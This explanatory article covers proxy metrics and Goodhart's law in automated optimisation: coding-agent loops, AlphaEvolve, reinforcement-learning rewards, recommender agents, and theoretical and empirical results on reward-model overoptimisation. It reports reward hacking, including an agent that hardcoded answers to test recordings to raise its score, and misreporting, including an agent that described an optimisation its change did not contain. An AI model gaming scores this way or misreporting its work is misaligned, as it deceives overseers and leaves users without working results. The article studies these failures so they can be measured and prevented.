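# Proxy metrics and user outcomes as objectives for automated optimisation

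## What an automated optimiser is told to improve

An automated optimiser is a process that proposes changes to something, scores each change and keeps the ones that score higher. Examples include a coding agent that rewrites a program overnight to make it faster, a training run that adjusts a language model's weights, and a system that tunes a video site by trying variants on live visitors. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the score measures, and the optimiser then uses only that score to choose between changes.

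The work is meant to improve the *outcome*, which is whether the user got done what they set out to do. Outcomes are hard to score. Finding out whether a programmer fixed a bug may take a conversation with the programmer, or a week's wait to see whether the bug comes back. So people substitute a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome because it is easier or faster to measure, or less noisy. *Performance Tip of the Week #70* (Kennelly, 2023), a note for Google engineers, gives a standard example in which engineers count or time requests because user satisfaction is hard to measure. It also mentions YouTube sessions that play on for several minutes after the viewer has left the computer, which raises the count of video plays even though nobody is watching.

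### The loop and its three forms

The simplest version of the loop is autoresearch, named after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A coding agent edits a script that trains a small language model, and the script runs for exactly five minutes. The agent then checks one number, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and keeps the edit only if that number improved. Then it tries another edit. According to the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the loop runs about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night.

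The same loop can improve anything that a script can score quickly, not only a training script. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used it to build part of a product that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. Given a noisy speech-recognition transcript, the program had to identify which verses the person recited and split the text accordingly. Under the written instructions, the agent tries one idea per experiment, saves the change to the version history, and runs a fixed scorecard that it cannot edit. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise rolls it back. It stops when the budget runs out, or after about 15 experiments without a gain. The score was the sum of three error rates (wrong verses, words in the wrong verse, and other speech mistaken for recitation), so a program that rejected every input scored 2.0 and a perfect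 one scored roughly zero. The version of the loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes a log of every hypothesis and result, from which the agent draws its next idea.

Autoresearch carries forward a single current version, while AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches over a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, a program must be correct and rank near the top to go back into the population. A *verifier*, usually a test suite, is the automatic check that decides whether a result counts as correct.

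The human user writes AlphaEvolve's evaluation function, and the system cannot change it. Writing a good one can be hard even in mathematics, where people can usually say exactly what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions.

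Reinforcement learning makes a model slightly more likely to act as it did in its better attempts, rather than keeping or discarding the attempts themselves. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the steps for the coding model in the company's code editor: pick a problem, let the model attempt it several times, score the attempts, and shift the model's weights towards whatever the better attempts did. The score, called the reward, covers correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, with extra terms for things like coding style and a penalty for opening to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

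The calculation that turns rewards into weight updates also affects what the model learns. Methods of this kind compare each attempt's reward with its group's average, and some then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct, but half score 1.00 and half score 1.01 because of style. After the division, the two halves get values of −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed with 0 and half had passed with 1. A trivial difference in style would then change the weights as much as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

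*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language-model agents do the work of engineers. One agent runs every five minutes, proposes changes to the model that ranks videos, and scores them on logged data. Once a day, a second agent ranks the accumulated candidates, tests the most promising on live viewers, and ends unpromising experiments. Its goal is to raise the *north star metrics*, the measured quantities that an organisation treats as closest to the outcome. For each configuration Φ, training finds the weights θ(Φ) that minimise a loss L. The search looks for the Φ that maximises M(θ(Φ)), where M stands for the north star metrics.

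A lower L does not guarantee a higher M. The YouTube engineers could not compare L across all their candidates, because some candidates changed the reward that the model learns to predict. A model that only has to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction, because clicks alone are easier to learn. An optimiser that can redefine the reward and is told to minimise the loss could therefore succeed by choosing a reward that is easy to predict. So the agent that redesigns rewards optimises a different score, such as how closely the model's predictions correspond to long watches.

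The three forms can also be combined. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train Cursor's model by reinforcement learning on what live users do with its edits, and ship a new version as often as every five hours (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it as a target. It comes from monetary policy, where central banks in the early 1970s began to target whichever measure of the money supply had until then moved most steadily with incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart's own account, reposted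 as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on audit in British universities (cited in McIntyre, 2000).

The law describes a tendency but does not quantify it. How far a proxy drifts from the outcome it stands for depends on several mechanisms and on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly the process selects for a high proxy score. One rough gauge of pressure is the number of candidates the process tries before keeping the best, so picking the best of ten thousand versions applies far more pressure than picking the better of two. Drift also depends on what the optimiser can access. In the first round of the Quran experiment, one of the two agents scored about ten times better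 than the other, largely by writing the answers to particular test recordings into its program. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the intended outcome.

### The signals, from cheap to costly

Software teams already sort their signals by speed. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter on practice at Google, lists where a bad change can be caught, from fastest to slowest: the programmer's own compile-and-debug cycle, automated tests before the change goes in, conflicts with other projects afterwards, testers in a staging environment, bug reports from internal users, and reports from outside users or the press. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar sequence for the code-suggestion model in Copilot, its coding assistant. Build and test pass rates come first, then trials by internal developers, then live A/B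 tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Few candidates reach the later stages. For another Copilot feature, GitHub trains dozens of models a month and exposes only the most promising to a small share of real requests.

| Signal | What it observes | Who or what produces it | Typical delay | One thing it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build success | Whether the code compiles and links | Compiler and build system | Seconds to minutes | Whether the program does the right thing |
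| Test pass rate | Whether the program behaves as its tests require | Test suite | Minutes to hours | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Latency and error rate | How fast the system responds and how often it fails outright | Benchmarks and server logs | Minutes on a benchmark, hours or days in live use | Whether a fast, error-free answer was any use |
| Accepted or kept edits | Whether the user takes a suggestion and leaves it in place | Users, through what they do | Seconds for acceptance, an hour or more for keeping | Whether the user read the edit before keeping it |
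| Complaints and ratings | The opinion of users who speak up | Users, on purpose | Minutes to days | Everybody who stays silent |
| Expert acceptance | Whether a qualified reviewer would take the work | Maintainers and other reviewers | Hours to days | Whether the change helps the people who use it |
| Retention | Whether users come back | Users, through what they do | Days to months | Whether they return out of satisfaction or for lack of an alternative |

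The delays are approximate and vary by product. Expert acceptance can arrive well before a retention figure, but it takes skilled people's time. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Kept edits and retention are *implicit feedback*, which the team infers from behaviour, while ratings and comments are *explicit feedback*, which users give on purpose. A user can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so "accepted" and "kept" are separate measures. GitHub first optimised Copilot for acceptance alone, found that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions, and added a count of the characters that users accept and retain.

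The user-level metrics at the bottom of the table are hard to optimise directly. In *Optimizing things*, the engineer Erik Bernhardsson says that a metric should ideally correlate highly with the real goal, give results that an experiment can tell apart, be fast to measure, and have a strong signal relative to noise. A recommender model's prediction error does very well on all of these except correlation, while user-level metrics correlate well with the goal but do poorly on the rest. Bernhardsson estimates that a two-week live test yields about one bit of information, namely which version won. The effects are also small. Each improvement that Wang and colleagues report moved the YouTube-wide metric by less than 0.1%.

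### A coding assistant that needs a score

In an invented example, a team wants an optimiser to tune its coding assistant. The optimiser can rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, change which tools the assistant may use, and adjust how long it works before answering. The team has to supply the score that the optimiser should improve. Users complete their task in 60% of sessions and leave a rating in 2%.

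In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions, 6,000 end with the task done, 4,000 end without it done, and 200 receive a rating. Those 200 could all come from the 6,000 or all from the 4,000, so the ratings could look very good or very bad with the same 60% completion rate. Real ratings are about as sparse. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on 0.6% of user turns and in 2% of conversations in a coding chat tool at Google. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of ratings for Anthropic's assistant Claude in late 2024 were positive, but warns that the people who rate are self-selected and their conversations may differ from the rest.

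An optimiser that uses build success as its score will keep a candidate that raises the build rate but leaves completion at 60%. The team will still be tempted to use that score, because build success is available within minutes for every session in which the assistant wrote code and costs almost nothing to measure.

A team that watched build success on a dashboard would run a smaller risk than an optimiser told to improve it, mostly because the team would try fewer changes. Suppose one change in a hundred raises the score without helping anyone. Someone who tries five changes has about a 5% chance of hitting such a change, and will probably look at it and question it. An optimiser that tries a hundred has about a 63% chance, and it keeps whatever scores higher. An optimiser can easily try that many. Wang and colleagues report that their agents run around 100 experiments a week, compared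 with one to ten under the manual workflow, and that engineer time per experiment fell from hours to zero. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent searches for models that are easy to interpret, and a run typically lasts 50 to 200 iterations. The instructions forbid the agent to pause and ask the human whether to go on, and if it stops anyway, an automatic prompt restarts it.

The programmer Hillel Wayne argues in *In Defense of Slow Feedback Loops* that faster feedback makes Goodhart's law take effect sooner. Faster measurement lets people check more changes, so they find more of the perverse ones. Many perverse gains are also tiny, and only a fast loop can detect them. Wayne calls this argument mostly speculation. The second point is a guess about what perverse gains look like, but the first seems hard to dispute if the proxy is fixed and has flaws to find.

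People still review the candidates that the automated loop selects. At YouTube, engineers supply the initial idea and review the live metrics at the end. In *MLE Agents* (2026), which describes agents that tune another large recommender, humans keep control of the objective, the final-model review and the live experiment. Such a review can stop a bad candidate before it ships, but it cannot recover one that would have helped users despite a poor proxy score, because the loop discards it before anyone sees it.

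## How far a proxy can be pushed before it stops helping

An optimiser that keeps whatever scores higher usually improves the outcome for a while, because people choose proxies that correlate with the outcome in ordinary cases. How long this lasts depends on the *error*, the difference between a candidate's score and its real value. If the error is just random noise, selecting harder keeps improving the outcome, though by less than it raises the score. If a few candidates have very large errors, the real gain peaks early and then shrinks while the score keeps rising.

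### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. They often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If an agent times 100 versions of a program once each and keeps the fastest, the winner is probably a fairly fast version that also had a lucky run, so a second timing will usually be slower. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it accordingly.

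*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which people observed its link to the outcome. Cutting a coding assistant's response time from 20 seconds to 10 may only remove duplicate searches, which users welcome. To reach one second, an optimiser may have to stop the assistant from reading the user's files. Sometimes the original relationship was too simple and left out terms that matter at the extremes. In other cases it held within the observed range but changes past some boundary. The change can be sharp in either case, which according to *Embedded Agency* makes extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

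*Causal* failure happens when somebody acts on a measure that predicts the goal but doesn't cause it. Projects with many tests tend to have few bugs, partly because careful teams write tests and also avoid bugs. An agent told to raise the number of tests can add hundreds of trivial ones without fixing any bugs. In the most blatant cases, an agent changes the measure directly, for example by turning off error logging to lower the error count.

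*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. If a package index ranks software libraries by downloads, an author can run a script that repeatedly downloads their own library. An incentive can also create the adversary. A company that pays programmers for each bug they fix gives them a reason to write bugs first. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

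### A drug that improved the measure and raised deaths

The standard cautionary example of causal failure comes from cardiology. Heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats (ventricular premature beats) are more likely to die than those with few. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors in the 1980s prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

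Fleming and DeMets discuss the trial in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), a review of measures that stand in for survival or health. A damaged heart produces both the extra beats and the risk of death, so the beats can predict death even if removing them saves nobody. The drugs also harmed the heart in a way that counting extra beats could not detect. Data on untreated patients could not have revealed this harm, however many patients there were, because the treatment caused it. A team that justifies a proxy with old logs faces the same limit, because the logs record how the proxy and the outcome moved together before anyone tried to move the proxy.

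### Choosing the best of N candidates

The effect of noise alone is easy to calculate. Suppose the proxy score is M = G + ξ, where G is a candidate's goal value and ξ is the error, and G and ξ are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimiser draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest M.

M is the sum of two independent variables with variance 1, so it has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages some value e(N), which is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The winning score therefore averages √2 × e(N), or 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58. G and ξ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of any given score:

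E[G | M] = M/2

The winner's expected goal value is then e(N)/√2, or 1.09 at N = 10, 1.77 at N = 100 and 2.29 at N = 1,000.

Adding candidates therefore still improves the winner, even though half of the winner's score is luck. An optimiser that selected on G directly would gain e(N), and one that selects on M gains 71% of that, which is also the correlation between M and G. Returns diminish as the number of candidates grows. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.68 to the winner's G, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.52.

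*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general version for independent normal variables. The share of any gain in score that goes to the goal G is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), where ξ is the noise. This share is always positive, so if the goal falls as the score rises, something other than this kind of noise must be the cause.

### Adding one loophole per thousand

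Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000, on average, exploits a loophole. In software, this could be a program that detects the test and prints the expected answer. These candidates all get the same score, which is higher than any other candidate's, but their goal value averages 0, the same as a randomly picked candidate's.

If the N candidates include a loophole, a loophole is selected and the expected goal value is 0. Otherwise, the expected goal value is e(N)/√2, as calculated earlier. The chance of drawing no loophole is 0.999^N, so the selected candidate's overall expected goal value is 0.999^N × e(N)/√2.

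| Candidates (N) | Expected goal value, noise only | Chance of at least one loophole | Expected goal value with loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | Over 99.9% | About 0 |

The expected goal value rises and then falls because the benefit of selection grows very slowly with N, while the chance of avoiding every loophole shrinks exponentially. It peaks at 1.61 when N is about 130. The chance of having hit a loophole by then is only 12%, so most teams that stop there will never have seen one. If loopholes are ten times rarer, the peak moves to about N = 900, and the chance of having hit one is again around 10%. Making loopholes rarer therefore allows more optimisation before the expected value starts to fall, but does not change the shape of the curve.

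The score doesn't show when further optimisation stops helping users, because it keeps rising until it reaches its maximum and then stays there. Loopholes can also be harmful rather than merely useless. If loopholes had an average goal value of −2, a search over 1,000 candidates would have an expected goal value of about −0.42, which is worse for users than picking a candidate at random.

### How the tail of the error matters

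The loophole example is a crude case of a general point about the *tails* of a distribution, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare very fast in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, so an occasional value is far larger than all the rest.

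In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a proxy score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They examine ρ_α, the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of candidates by score, as α shrinks to zero. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, ρ_α is near zero, so a higher score is useless. In the *strong* form, ρ_α is negative, so a higher score is harmful. Which form appears depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ.

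| Goal G | Error ξ | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal value climbs and then stays level, and the correlation is exactly zero |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the goal value rises and then falls back to its level without selection |
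| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation goes to 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation turns negative |

Even when the error is independent of the goal value, selection can produce a negative correlation between goal value and score among the surviving candidates. Suppose a candidate needs a score of at least m to survive. One with goal value g then needs an error of at least m − g. If errors follow a power law, those above this minimum exceed it by an average amount proportional to the minimum. Candidates with lower goal values need larger errors, so the ones that survive exceed m by more on average and have higher scores.

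El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how strictly candidates can be selected by a proxy when its errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is bounded. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, being more selective than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not apply to every distribution. In their example where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harm begins only at far stricter selection.

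El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a small recommender system in which past recommendations change what the user wants, an effect the proxy underestimates. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the best proxy score has a goal value of 986, while the best available is 56,539. The simulation shows that optimising a proxy can fail almost completely even when its correlation with the goal looks ordinary, though they do not consider so simple a model compelling evidence about real systems.

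### Penalising distance from the starting point

Training often includes a penalty to discourage extreme behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and a language model then trains to score well on it. The trainer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximises E[U] − β × D, where U is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new model's outputs of log(new probability / old probability), which is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

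*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats reward as the sum of true utility and error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a new model can exceed any reward target while diverging arbitrarily little from the original. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the utility is light-tailed, such a model can have a very high reward but almost the same utility as before. This part of the argument does not require the error to be independent of utility.

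The construction behind the proof makes very rare, very high-scoring outputs less rare. If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. Raising that frequency to once in a thousand increases the average error from 1.5 to about 16.5. The divergence is only about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence from generating two answers and keeping the better one. The model behaves as before in 999 outputs out of 1,000, so its usefulness hardly changes.

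When tails are light, extreme outputs are so improbable that the optimiser cannot make them common without a lot of divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X and the utility V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They find the same split between heavy and light tails when the optimiser accepts any output whose reward exceeds a threshold t, which is close to picking the best of N. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently thicker than the utility's, E[V | X + V ≥ t] falls back to E[V] as t rises. If the error is independent of the utility and its tail is thin enough, the same expectation goes to infinity.

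These results describe which models exist or are optimal, and an actual training run may find something else. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and they point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. Many software scores are bounded, since a test pass rate cannot go above 100%. But the loophole in the earlier example also had a fixed top score, so a bound removes infinite errors without removing candidates that reach the maximum without doing the work.

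### Dropping independence

The reassuring results above assume that a candidate's error is unrelated to its goal value, which is doubtful in practice. For example, a program that cheats on its tests has a large error because it passes them without doing the job.

Even if the error averages zero at every goal value, selecting harder on the proxy may not keep raising the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for candidates whose goal value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates with large errors, and the expected goal value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues state the limit as 0, but working it through gives 1. The expected goal value stays bounded in either case.) In a worse case from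 El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is thicker for worse candidates. Selection then drives the expected goal value to minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two dependent cases in detail. In one, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error (a > b). For a high threshold m,

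E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The goal therefore keeps rising in proportion to the score, even though the correlation between the two goes to zero among the candidates that pass selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form. Under their assumptions, a positive covariance lowers the goal's share of the score and a negative one raises it.

In the other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to occur with small goal values. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value falls to 0, its lowest possible value. They call this "strong", a stricter use of the word than in the 2024 paper, where a negative correlation was enough. Surprisingly, the goal value falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, whereas with independent errors a thicker tail is worse. The relationship between error and goal can therefore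 matter as much as the thickness of the error's tail.

### Formal definitions of reward hacking

The first formal definition sets a very high standard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected totals that a policy π earns under two reward functions, such as the proxy and the goal. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

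J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is *unhackable* if no switch from one available policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the goal.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set above a better one, though it produces some ties. This changes if the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise just the kitchen, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is much worse for the owner.

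A randomised policy can mix two fixed behaviours in any proportion, and almost any disagreement between proxy and goal will show up in some mixture. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. Restricting the set to policies that already do well on the proxy, or that are nearly deterministic, does not help. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but they must never reverse the goal's ordering of any two policies, and no noisy measurement can guarantee that.

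Under the definition given by Skalse and colleagues, practically every proxy in software is hackable, so the label does not help anyone choose between them. They call the definition "arguably too strict". It takes into account behaviour that achieves the real goal very well but scores badly on the proxy, even though an optimiser is unlikely ever to find it. Optimising a hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking.

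Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies in practice. A proxy need only correlate positively with the goal under a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as the less strict of the two.

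Laidlaw and colleagues tested proxy optimisation in a simple grid world and four more realistic settings: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and language-model training. In the traffic simulator, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps never moved. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In all five settings, plain optimisation of the proxy produced a lower true reward than the base policy.

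Whether a run counts as hacking under this definition depends on the baseline. In the loophole example, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 cuts the expected goal value from 1.60 to 0.84. Users lose about half the benefit but are still better off than with a random candidate, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as hacking. A team that judges a finished run this way should also check whether a shorter run would have done better.

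### Reward-model curves from 2022 and what came after

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a small model and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

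They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For the best of n answers the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then comes down. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mostly to regressional failure, and β mostly to extremal failure, as the optimised answers drift away from anything the reward model saw in training. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Starting from a larger language model made little difference to where the peak fell.

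In their set-up, a KL penalty acted like early stopping: it halted the run at a lower divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. Their formula suggests that refreshing the reward model would help more. Splitting a run into k stages, with new labels at each stage, should add β × d × log k to the final gold score, assuming the constants stay the same across stages. Refreshing the model does not reduce ordinary noise.

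Later work by Laidlaw and colleagues qualified these results, finding that the type of penalty matters. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning lowered their language model's true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty, it rose to 16.81 instead, and with a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which is far heavier for outputs that the original model would almost never produce, it rose to 16.94. They did not train on the "true" reward model for comparison because they found that optimisation could exploit it too.

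Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model looked light-tailed on random strings of tokens, the word fragments that such models read. The larger model looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, but its results on random strings were ambiguous. A targeted search for strings that the larger model scores highly also found none that would greatly raise the average reward with little divergence. Using the best string found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.03 and required more than 13 units of divergence. Under their theorem, light-tailed and independent errors should not cause a decline, but Gao and colleagues had observed one.

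Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is dependence between the reward model's error and utility. Answers that exploit the error may also have features that people dislike, so raising the error lowers the utility. For example, a reward model that had learned that longer is better would score a very long answer highly, even though people would dislike it. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open models. Dependence seems the more natural explanation, since a reward model's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over good and bad answers, but nobody in this exchange measured it directly.

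Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure in their experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so. That warning now applies to coding agents, which can read a scoring script and write a program tailored to it, as one agent did in the Quran experiment.

### What a team can estimate

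Teams commonly defend a proxy by reporting its correlation with the outcome on past work, but this gives little information about the candidates an optimiser will pick. In the loophole example, score and goal have a correlation of 0.71 among honest candidates. If the loophole scores 10, nearly twice the average top score in a batch of 10,000 honest candidates, including it at its natural rate of one in 1,000 lowers the correlation over all candidates only to 0.69. A sample of 100 candidates has a 90% chance of containing no loophole, in which case the estimate does not change.

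A correlation measured on ordinary candidates extends to the extremes in one case, when goal and error are jointly normal, because the expected goal value is then a linear function of the score. But data on ordinary candidates can hardly confirm that this pattern holds far beyond their range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much a correlation r can guarantee when nothing else is known. In units of standard deviations,

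gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the base. For the best of N candidates, χ² equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). With normally distributed scores and r = 0.71, the right-hand side is positive only up to N = 12. With r = 0.9 it stays positive up to N = 57. An overnight run of autoresearch tries about 100 candidates. Searches past these limits often do help, as the noise-only calculation shows, but the correlation can no longer vouch for them.

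In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a fixed limit. They are right about the breaking point if a team has only the proxy, but a team that can also measure the goal on some candidates can sometimes predict it. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve on searches of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the result for searches of up to 60,000. This worked because they had a gold score for every answer and because the error changed smoothly as the search grew, whereas a sudden loophole would have made the prediction wrong.

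It is more useful to measure the goal value of the top scorers. A team can draw a pool of 1,000 candidates, for example, rank them by proxy score, and have experts judge the highest-ranked ones. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to get results for every smaller search from one large pool. If the pool has K candidates, the one in position i from the bottom has probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n) of being the top scorer in a random sample of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each candidate's goal value by that probability and adding the results gives the expected goal value for a search of size n. For K = 1,000 and n = 100, the top 50 candidates carry more than 99% of the weight, so judging only those 50 gives nearly the same estimate as judging all 1,000.

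Inspecting the top-scoring candidates also finds loopholes with far fewer inspections than random checks need. If a team inspects n random candidates and finds no loophole, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that loopholes are rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 inspections. In a pool ranked by score, any loophole with an outsized score is among the first few entries. The pool has to be about as large as the planned search, though, since 1,000 candidates have a 37% chance of containing no loophole even when one in 1,000 exploits it. It also has to come from the optimiser's current output, because a system that builds each round on its previous winners, as AlphaEvolve and reinforcement learning do, soon produces candidates that the first pool did not contain.

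## What build success, latency and error rate miss

Build success, latency and error rate measure the software, and users can fail in ways that leave all three unchanged or even improve them.

### Build success

A compiler checks that code follows the grammar of its language, that every name refers to something and, in many languages, that values have the right types. A linter reads code without running it and flags patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as a variable that nothing uses. Neither tool is given a description of what the program is meant to do. If a shop wants to offer a 20% discount and the code subtracts 20 dollars, the code compiles and a linter will probably find nothing wrong.

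Code can also build successfully without making the improvement it was written to make. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that a coding agent wrote for wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio. The change was supposed to store a recording's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks a stored field before reusing the data but never sets that field, so it recomputes the data every time. The project's owner merged the change after four minutes. In another project, softmaple, an agent described an optimisation that its change did not contain, and the build output was byte-for-byte identical to the old one.

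In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between code that builds and code that works. They gave coding agents the original issue reports for 19 improvements that people had made to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, but withheld the human fixes. Each task was to make the compiler replace a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient equivalent. Four models tried every task three times, for a total of 228 runs.

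Of the 228 patches, 227 built. The other used undeclared names, and the agent submitted it without compiling it. Only 51 patches passed the project's tests for the improvement. Xu and colleagues also generated up to 1,000 variants of each task's test programs and checked the results with a formal verifier and a cost estimator. They counted 133 patches as valid on every variant, meaning that the patches preserved the program's behaviour and did not make it slower overall. Of these, only 54 also did no worse than the human patch.

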